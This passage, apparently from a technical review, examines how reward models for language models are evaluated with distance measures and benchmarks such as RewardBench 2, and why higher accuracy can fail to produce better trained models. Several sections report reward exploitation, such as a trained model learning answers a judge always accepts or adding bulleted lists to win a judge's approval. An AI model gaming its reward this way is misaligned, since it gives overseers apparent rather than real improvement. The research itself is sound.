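The other suggestion is to learn reward functions in several ways and see which ones are close together. Gleave and colleagues argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar results. Nyanhongo and colleagues provide some evidence that distances can find such groups. They inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents and tried to identify each agent from the reward functions nearest to its own. Averaged over 28 combinations of task and reward type, using EPIC identified the correct agent about 2.6 percentage points more often than using correlation without correction for shaping, and using SRRD did so about 6.4 points more often.

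Finding a group of reward functions that are close to each other doesn't show that they are right. Their agreement is evidence only if the methods that produced them would make different mistakes. Reward models trained on labels from the previous section's misleading camera angle, for example, would be close to each other because they all share the same error.

### Recent uses, and a test that found no connection

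Most recent uses of these distances are in research where a true reward exists. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a STARC distance to study how wrong assumptions about people affect the rewards inferred from their behaviour. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between vision-language reward models and the true reward in every environment tested. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise its EPIC distance. A low distance is then weaker evidence of quality, because the model was trained to produce it.

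The strongest evidence against relying on these distances comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The paper reports the EPIC distance between the benchmark's own reward and the best reward function from each round of four automated design methods. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. On four tasks involving simulated bodies and simple machines, they were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74. The designed reward functions were clearly related to the benchmark's, but the closer ones did not tend to score better on the benchmark. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the first set of tasks and +0.08 on the second. The reward functions also did not generally get closer to the benchmark's over successive rounds. Over five rounds on the arm tasks, the distance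 fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

How the researchers measured distance may account for part of this. They used only transitions from a competent policy, the same kind of data that made Mirage look perfect. They also included only the best candidate from each round, which left out the failures that would have been easiest to detect by measuring distance. And each agent had a limited number of training steps, so a reward function that was easier to learn from could win even if it was further from the benchmark's.

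The distances suggest another explanation. In PointMaze, the reward functions that trained good agents were within 0.10 of the true reward function, and the AIRL ones that trained bad agents were at least 0.40 away. Most of the automatically designed ones fall between those values, a range where the PointMaze experiment had no learned reward functions. Distances from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but a designer with several candidates at 0.2 or 0.3 has little reason to expect the closest one to train the best agent.

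## Accuracy tests for language-model reward models, and whether they predict the trained model

The designer of a chatbot has no true reward function to compare a reward model against, so the usual test uses prompts with answers that people or programs have already judged. The score is the share of those judgements that the reward model reproduces. Such tests are quick. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its test takes about 8 minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. Whether such a test is useful depends on whether the reward models that score well also train better language models.

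### How the tests score a reward model

In the simplest test, each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The score is pairwise accuracy, which is a rescaled TAC when there are no ties. Random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 items.

Its successor, RewardBench 2, requires the reward model to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing passes 25% of the items. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer 2.1 and the wrong answers 0.3, 1.4 and 2.6. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly but fails the item, because a wrong answer has the highest score. If the three comparisons were independent, a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy would pass 0.9³ = 73% of the items. The real figure should be somewhat higher, because a correct answer with a high score tends to beat all three wrong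 ones. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and the new format probably explains part of the drop.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% come from people's real conversations with chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked that none appeared in twenty common tests of language models. To avoid relying on people's tastes, they used programs to check whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, required two language models to agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, and verified every maths item by hand. One domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit in Ties for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for leaving a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. The final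 score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 prompts in the largest domain.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) presented a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Half of it tests agreement with people's preferences, using 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The best judge they tested, a combination of several language models, matched only 69% of the votes. Careless votes and differences in taste must account for some of the mismatches. The other half has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all from the same language model, and a program marks every answer right or wrong.

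### A number or a written judgement

Most reward models described so far output a number. Engineers build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a single output and training the model on comparisons. A generative reward model instead writes its verdict in words, often after some reasoning, and any capable chatbot can serve as one with suitable instructions.

On a benchmark, a generative model can either pick the best of the four answers or rate each one from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues tried both methods and kept each model's better result. Models often gave several answers the same rating, so a correct answer that tied with one other for first place earned half a point. The highest score on RewardBench 2 at publication was 84.1, from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote judgements, scored 79.5 overall but beat that model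 in maths, 89.8 to 77.6.

Training requires converting the reward model's written verdict into a number, and accuracy does not measure how well that conversion works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three methods. In the method the developers chose, the reward model compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and picks one of five verdicts, from strongly against to strongly in favour, which the software maps to a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward model instead rated each answer separately, the ratings for a prompt clustered in about a quarter of the range. When the developers used the model's internal preference scores instead of its verdict, answers that were barely better than the reference, or no better, earned almost the maximum reward. A pairwise test could give all three versions the same accuracy, because it records only which answer wins.

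### Choosing an answer and changing the model

Best-of-N selection is one of the two main ways developers use reward models. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Picking the highest-scoring answer is nearly the same task as a best-of-four test, so a benchmark should predict well how a reward model performs at it.

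Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model's weights to earn higher scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Over many rounds, the language model can move towards answers that it would almost never have written at the start, and that no benchmark includes. Researchers measure this movement with the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of all answers are unchanged. For best-of-N selection it is at most

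ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or about 1.8 for N = 16. PPO has no such limit, although developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The same reward models can therefore perform differently in the two uses. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a larger reward model scored answers to 500 new prompts in place of the true reward. Three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but when the researchers trained a language model on each with PPO, two of the three soon made the language model worse.

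A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), falls between these. The reward model labels a fixed set of answer pairs once, and the language model then trains on those pairs. The language model's weights change, but the reward model doesn't score its new answers during training, so it can't keep finding errors in the reward model.

### Ten reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and outcome in an experiment where they controlled the errors. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each one then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the candidate delivered:

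share of improvement = (J_candidate − J_start) / (J_true − J_start)

J is the language model's average true reward, measured before training, after optimisation on the candidate reward, and after optimisation on the true reward. If these values are 1, 2.2 and 3, optimising on the candidate achieves 60% of the improvement that optimising on the true reward does.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's tau was 0.66 and 0.47, respectively, which means that accuracy put about 83% and 73% of candidate pairs in the right order. The most accurate candidate was often not the best one to train with. Under PPO, it scored about as well on the researchers' measure as if it had always ranked second out of nine.

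Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy could still produce language models of quite different quality. The conditions also favoured accuracy, since all ten reward models had the same starting point and the same kind of error, and the test prompts were the ones used for optimisation. The 90 combinations came from only ten reward models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 independent results.

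The researchers also worked out when accuracy would be enough. Suppose a candidate's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Let d be the true reward's share of the variance in the score. An answer whose score is s points above average is then, on average, d × s points better in truth. Their formula for the pairwise accuracy a simplifies to

a = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π, so d = sin²(π(a − ½)).

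When accuracy is 65%, 21% of the apparent improvement is real. This share rises to 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. In this model, accuracy determines how good the outcome will be, and choosing answers with higher scores never lowers their average quality.

The best-of-N results did not always follow this curve. With one reward model as the ground truth, true quality hardly fell as selection intensified, but with another it fell for nearly every candidate. Errors in real reward models are not independent noise. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, selection will keep favoring long answers.

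The choice of test pairs had some effect on how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For best-of-N selection, the most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO changes the language model more, to the point where differences between good answers matter. Using answers written by the language model to be trained did not consistently improve the prediction. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 on most measures, but the advantage largely disappeared when the total number of human comparisons was held fixed.

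### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human votes to judge the trained models, whereas Wen and colleagues had used a reward model in place of human judgement. They chose nine popular reward models that had done well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers. The highest-scoring answer was labelled as preferred and a randomly chosen one as rejected. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes on them and three unmodified models.

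The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the untrained model's was 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced a language model that people liked no better than the untrained one, even though all nine came from the upper part of a leaderboard. Each rating had a margin of error of about ten points, so the votes separate the top of the list from the bottom but are little help in ordering the models in between.

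The researchers compared these ratings with 12 measures across 12 domains. Simple accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, which makes sense if training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

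One of the failed measures compared the users' ranking of the 20 chatbots in the vote data with the ranking implied by each reward model's judgements. How well the two matched had almost no relation to the outcome of training. A reward model can learn which chatbots people like from their general style and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one by the same chatbot, and DPO in this experiment used only answers from one language model.

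The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain and may be too high. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures after seeing the results makes a high figure more likely. The test votes and the outcome votes also came from users of the same website, so a style those users like would raise scores on both. When the researchers adjusted the outcome for style, its correlations with the vote-based measures fell slightly, but its correlations with the measures based on right-or-wrong answers did not.

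### RewardBench 2 and the plateau

Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For best-of-N selection, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, to generate 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result across the seven tests was 0.87. They used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of answer hardly mattered.

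For reinforcement learning, the same language model was trained with PPO on 17 of the reward models separately, and its scores on nine tasks were averaged after each run. Its average before this training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
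| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark scores of the nine strong reward models in the first row span almost 19 points, but the scores of the language models trained with them using PPO span only 1.2 points. The best language model overall, which scored 60.7, was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score in the group, 55.5. Within the group, the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine reward models.

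The benchmark does clearly identify the three weak reward models, which the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels. Training with the one that scored 6.1 reduced the language model's result from 54.1 to 38.0. Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and the result of PPO. Without the three weak ones, the correlation is −0.72. A benchmark can therefore appear to be a good or a very poor predictor depending on whether the sample includes reward models that nobody would use in practice.

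The benchmark may not be the only reason for the plateau. A version of Tulu trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, so about 60 may be the highest score this language model can reach on these nine tasks with this data. The tasks may also miss improvements that people would notice. And the researchers report the best version saved during each PPO run, over a range of settings, so their results don't show when a reward model improves the language model for a while and then makes it worse. This matters to anyone who can't test every saved version.

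### The starting point of the reward model

The three reward models in the last row of the table have the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 selection. Yet the one with the top score, 72.6, improved the language model by only 0.4 points when used for PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, because these three reward models began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than as a member of the Tulu family. Both families come from Llama 3.1 8B but differ in the later training that turned it into a chatbot, so sharing that original model isn't enough. The two reward models in the third row had the right lineage but had learned from prompts unlike those used for PPO, and they lost less performance.

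It is unclear why lineage matters. In a separate test with 977 prompts, reward models had a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from their own family of language models. This shows that a reward model's starting point affects its scores, but the researchers did not show that this effect causes the loss.

The evidence is also thin, consisting of three reward models from a single other starting point and one language model. The researchers left out other model families because they use a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, which makes the training harder to set up. They also didn't train Llama Instruct on reward models built from Tulu, so the three Llama reward models might simply be bad for PPO. Lowering the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not close the gap, which rules out too strong a penalty as the explanation. Frick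 and colleagues found that a mismatched reward model can still work well, at least under DPO. One built on InternLM2, an unrelated language model, raised Llama's rating from 1178 to 1204, the third-best result of the nine.

Malik and colleagues recommend copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model. Training a new reward model takes much less compute than finding out after a PPO run that the downloaded one doesn't match the language model.

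### Testing the skill that training should improve

A benchmark may also fail because it tests the wrong subject. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models recognise answers that fit a particular culture. It covers common knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, with 8,576 items that each have one suitable answer and several unsuitable ones. Language models wrote the suitable answers using reference material about the right culture, and the unsuitable ones using material that did not match. Seven of the ten highest-scoring reward models on CARB were generative.

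The researchers then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the trained models on three tests of cultural knowledge in many languages, and compared how well the results were predicted by CARB and by M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages. CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results (r² above 0.6), and M-RewardBench for less than 10%. CARB was also the better predictor for best-of-16 selection, which was tested with 20 reward models.

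An r² of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.77, and one of 0.1 to 0.32. With 17 reward models, the 95% intervals for these correlations run from 0.46 to 0.91 and from −0.19 to 0.69. The study is therefore good evidence that CARB predicts these results, but weaker evidence that it predicts them much better than M-RewardBench does. Part of CARB's advantage could also come from the language model GPT-4o, which wrote and translated many of CARB's prompts and also graded the trained models on two of the three outcome tests. If GPT-4o has a mistaken idea of a culture, the mistake could affect both the CARB scores and the outcome scores.

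M-RewardBench tests general skills, so its scores are unsurprisingly a poor guide to cultural knowledge. It might be the better of the two benchmarks for a designer who wanted to improve reasoning in other languages. Similarly, the maths section of RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-N results in maths and coding especially well. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy on a category of prompts tended to predict best-of-N results in that category, but this did not hold under PPO. The correlation between maths accuracy and maths results under PPO was only 0.15, perhaps because training on all the prompts together lets each category affect the others.

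Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, goes further and questions whether general benchmarks are useful at all. A company's reward model has to enforce that company's rules, such as which requests to refuse, so two companies' reward models can disagree without either being wrong. Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old program with 550 million parameters that only grades translations, on the hardest translation items in M-RewardBench. CometKiwi beat the much larger GPT-4o by 7 points on translations from English into German and by 6 on those from English into Chinese, but lost by 12 points on German into English and by 18 on Chinese into English. An average over subjects would hide these differences, which matter to someone building a translator.

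Even when the subject matches, a reward model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues altered answers in CARB by changing either the cultural fact or only surface features such as the wording, the language or the name of the culture. The better reward models' scores changed mainly when the fact did, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the surface features. *R-Align* (2026), a study of generative reward models, checks the reasons the models give as well as their accuracy. In its tests on three benchmarks, accuracy alone had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of training.

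### A ranking of six

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can identify what a particular person wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that the user who asked it wants covered. The preferred answer covers these points, while the rejected one is fluent and mostly accurate but omits them. The best reward model reached 76% accuracy in its strongest subject. In the main test, the reward models were given no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user's wishes overlapped with what most people like.

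The paper reports that the benchmark predicts the results of training better than two earlier personalised tests do, with rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for the earlier tests. These correlations were computed from only six reward models, three from each of two families. With so few models, a benchmark unrelated to the outcome would still show a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four, and at least 0.26 about one time in three.

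The result depends mostly on one reward model, InternLM2 1.8B. It came last on the benchmark with an average accuracy of 54%, little better than guessing, but second in both the PPO and best-of-16 outcomes. Without it, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome would rise from 0.37 to 0.9 for PPO and from 0.26 to 0.7 for best-of-16 selection. None of these correlations can be trusted, because adding or removing one reward model changes the conclusion.

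The paper also reports a score of 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark ranked the best reward model first, which a random order would do one time in six. With six items, ranking the best one first guarantees a score of about 0.90 or more, even if the other five are in reverse order. The paper supports its rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly 800 to 1,100 questions per subject. Those intervals show that the benchmark scores are precise, but they do not make the correlation more certain, because it is calculated from only six reward models.

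The individual results are more informative than the correlations. The language model being trained had half a billion parameters, and a larger one graded its answers against each user's list. Its average grade was 0.14 before training. Best-of-16 selection raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23 with each of the six reward models. PPO, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, raised it to 0.33 with the two best reward models but lowered it to 0.09 and 0.08 with two others. The worst of these, InternLM2 20B, had an average accuracy of 66%, twelve points higher than the much smaller InternLM2 model that came second. None of the three InternLM2 reward models came from the same family as the language model being trained, which was a Qwen model, so a family mismatch can't explain why one failed and two succeeded.

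### Which differences the tests can detect

The table below gives the correlations with a 95% interval for each, treating the reward models as independent samples.

| Study and outcome | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO | 17 | 0.77 or more | 0.46 to 0.91 for 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
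| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Ma, Gao and colleagues, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |

The real uncertainty is larger because many of the reward models share a starting point or training data. Even the 113 in the first row include many variants that the researchers trained from a few language models.

Only the result for best-of-N selection is precise enough to rely on. For reinforcement learning, the range of quality among the reward models compared seems to matter more than the design of the test. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with each other across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, which included some very bad ones. But among the nine good reward models chosen by Frick and colleagues, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. Both findings make sense if the tests reliably identify bad reward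 models but can't rank good ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern from training a language model with 7 billion parameters. Higher RewardBench scores went with better reward models overall, but did not always lead to better results, and training with a small reward model mainly made the language model's answers longer.

One way to improve the tests is to weight errors by the harm they are expected to do in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which answers become more likely during training. An error on an answer that the language model almost never writes has little effect. The same is usually true of an error that leaves an answer's score below the current average. If the average score is 0.5 and a poor answer gets 0.3 when it deserves 0.1, training makes it rarer in either case. The proofs assume a much simplified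 language model and a single prompt. But for real models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, weighted accuracy usually correlated better with the outcome of training than unweighted accuracy did, although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

This kind of weighting depends on which language model the reward model will train, so a public leaderboard with one score per reward model can't provide it. It requires answers from that language model and a way to judge them, but not a training run.

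Larger studies would show whether such refinements work. With 17 reward models, a correlation must exceed 0.48 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The threshold is 0.67 with nine models and 0.81 with six. Each additional reward model requires the full training run that the benchmark is meant to replace, and Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost.

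## Why a reward model that scores better can train a worse model

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can mislead because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are or what they are based on. It also can't cover the new answers that the language model learns to write during training. Researchers have traced failures to each of these three gaps.

### Rewards that are too flat

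Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO make an answer more likely when it scores above the average and less likely when it scores below. If all the answers a language model is likely to write get nearly the same score, training barely changes their probabilities, even if the reward model ranks them all correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers the language model would write. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least a constant multiplied by

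(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

however accurate the reward model is. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly as training proceeds. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It sets only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

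Suppose a language model is equally likely to write three answers, and two reward models score them.

| | True value | Flat rewards | Spread-out rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Answer C | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.167 |

The variances differ by a factor of 2,500, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer with the flat rewards. For the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer, the initial speed is easy to calculate. The true reward rises at a rate of

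Σ p² × (true value − its average) × (reward − its average),

where p is the probability of each answer. This gives 0.0011 for the flat rewards and 0.028 for the spread-out ones, so the less accurate reward model starts 25 times as fast. Both rank answer C first and would lead to it eventually, but engineers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, so it still ranked every pair of answers correctly. On a common scale, the sixth model's scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the starting model's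 own answers correctly, but the perfectly accurate one raised the true reward significantly more slowly. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and some could make the language model worse.

After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With only six reward models, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy is due in large part to the flattened reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show how often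 an ordinary reward model is this flat.

Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Two answers that one language model writes often may be rare for another, so a reward model that separates only those two will train the first model but not the second. In an experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the best reward model changed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance for every language model had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4. It produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in the true reward, so a reward model needs accuracy as well as variance.

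Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it picks the top answer whether the margin is 0.01 or 1. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for best-of-N. This may be partly why benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### What rescaling and normalisation change

The flat rewards in the example are the true values divided by 50, plus a constant. Multiplying them by 50 would fix the problem, which raises the question of whether flatness is only a matter of units.

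A reward model's scores can vary widely overall but hardly at all among the answers a competent language model writes. This happens, for example, if it gives −1 to gibberish and between 0.49 and 0.51 to every sensible answer. Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the rewards in preliminary experiments, and the pattern of results stayed the same. They suggest that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few sampled answers can be mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards enlarges that noise too. Larger rewards also weaken any penalty for moving away from the starting model, because multiplying every reward by 50 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 50.

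GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, subtracting the average score of the group of answers and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the flat rewards become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the spread-out ones become 0, −1.22 and 1.22. The true reward now rises twice as fast with the flat rewards as with the spread-out ones, because the flat rewards have the right order and the small differences between them no longer matter.

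However, the division enlarges errors along with real differences. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. With the true values as rewards, errors make up 0.06% of the variance in the scores. With the flat rewards, they make up 60%. Normalisation scales both sets of scores to the same variance without changing these shares, so the errors influence training much more with the flat rewards.

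*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models that act over several steps, proves that in GRPO the smallest possible noise in the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), random variation of about 0.00001 grew to 1 after normalisation when all the answers in a group deserved the same reward. Training improved substantially once the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the same change helped when the rewards were noisy scores but had little effect when they were sparse and free of noise.

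The damage doesn't always occur. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. After normalisation, a group in which one answer matched one person out of 40 could carry as much weight as a group in which an answer matched all 40. One training run on these rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different language model and a control on length, went well, and the division in the normalisation step helped.

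Training with GRPO depends little on the absolute size of the rewards and mainly on how large the real differences between answers to the same prompt are compared with the reward model's errors. Accuracy on pairs of the language model's own answers reflects this ratio, but accuracy on answers from other models may not. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on other models' answers correctly ranked 76% of pairs from other models and 59% of pairs from Pythia.

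### A judge that gives everything full marks

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which accuracy was good but rewards were almost constant. Its judges scored answers to science questions against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. Some judges wrote a yes or no for each criterion. Others, called probes, used a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and gives a probability that the answer meets the criterion. The researchers trained the same language model separately with each judge's rewards, using GRPO, and had GPT-4o grade the results. Before this training, the model scored 0.232.

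| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Standard deviation within groups | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The larger probe had slightly higher agreement with GPT-4o than the smaller one, measured by an F1 score that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed, but it trained a clearly worse model. In every group of answers the researchers examined, the larger probe scored all four answers above 0.95. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, so a difference between 0.9995 and 1 could change the language model as much as a difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

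Xie and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. They examined eight groups per judge, all from step 800, near the end of the comparison. By then the language model may have learned to write answers that the larger probe always accepts. The constant rewards would then be a result of training, not the original problem. One of the model's answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. They also trained only one language model with each judge, and the 95% intervals for the two probes' results, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, just overlap. Spread alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the judge with the most spread came second.

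### Errors that speed up learning

A mistake in the reward, such as scoring a mediocre answer too low, can also help training. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the language model already writes it often.

Suppose a language model writes a bad answer (true value 0) 9% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 90% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average value is 0.46, so the mediocre answer is slightly above average. The simplest policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and training changes that number at a rate equal to the answer's probability multiplied by its lead over the average. The rate is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.54 = 0.0054 for the excellent one. Training on the true reward therefore begins by making the mediocre answer even more likely.

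A faulty reward model that gives the mediocre answer 0 lowers the average to 0.01. The rates become −0.009 for the mediocre answer and 0.0099 for the excellent one, so the excellent answer now becomes more likely from the start. This reward model would score lower on an accuracy test because it fails to separate the mediocre answer from the bad one. Shang and colleagues found a practical version of the problem in tasks where a program checks the answer. Giving partial credit can slow training if the language model is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

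Whether such an error helps depends on how likely the model was to give each answer before training. If it already gave the excellent answer often, scoring the mediocre one too low would help little, and would do harm on any prompt where the mediocre answer was the best available.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two judges can also agree on a benchmark because the features they rely on happen to occur together there. Suppose a judge always picks the answer with a bulleted list, and that answer is better in 75% of the test pairs. The judge gets a respectable accuracy of 75%. But a language model trained on its verdicts can learn to put a list in every answer, good or bad, and the judge then cannot tell them apart.

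*R-Align* compares two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction-following and conversation, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

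To look for the cause, the researchers checked the written reasons. In one example, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and the better reply is the sympathetic one. The judge chooses it, but because its bulleted list is easy to scan. The researchers call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a data set of human preferences, it was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. They also define a fidelity score, the share of all verdicts that are right for the right reason:

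fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

This is 0.747 × 0.41 = 31% for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.60 = 44% for Qwen3-14B, a gap that accuracy did not show.

On HelpSteer3, fidelity correlated with the trained models' average results at 0.947, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. These figures come from seven judges, and much of the gap is due to one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still predicts the results better on all three benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin.

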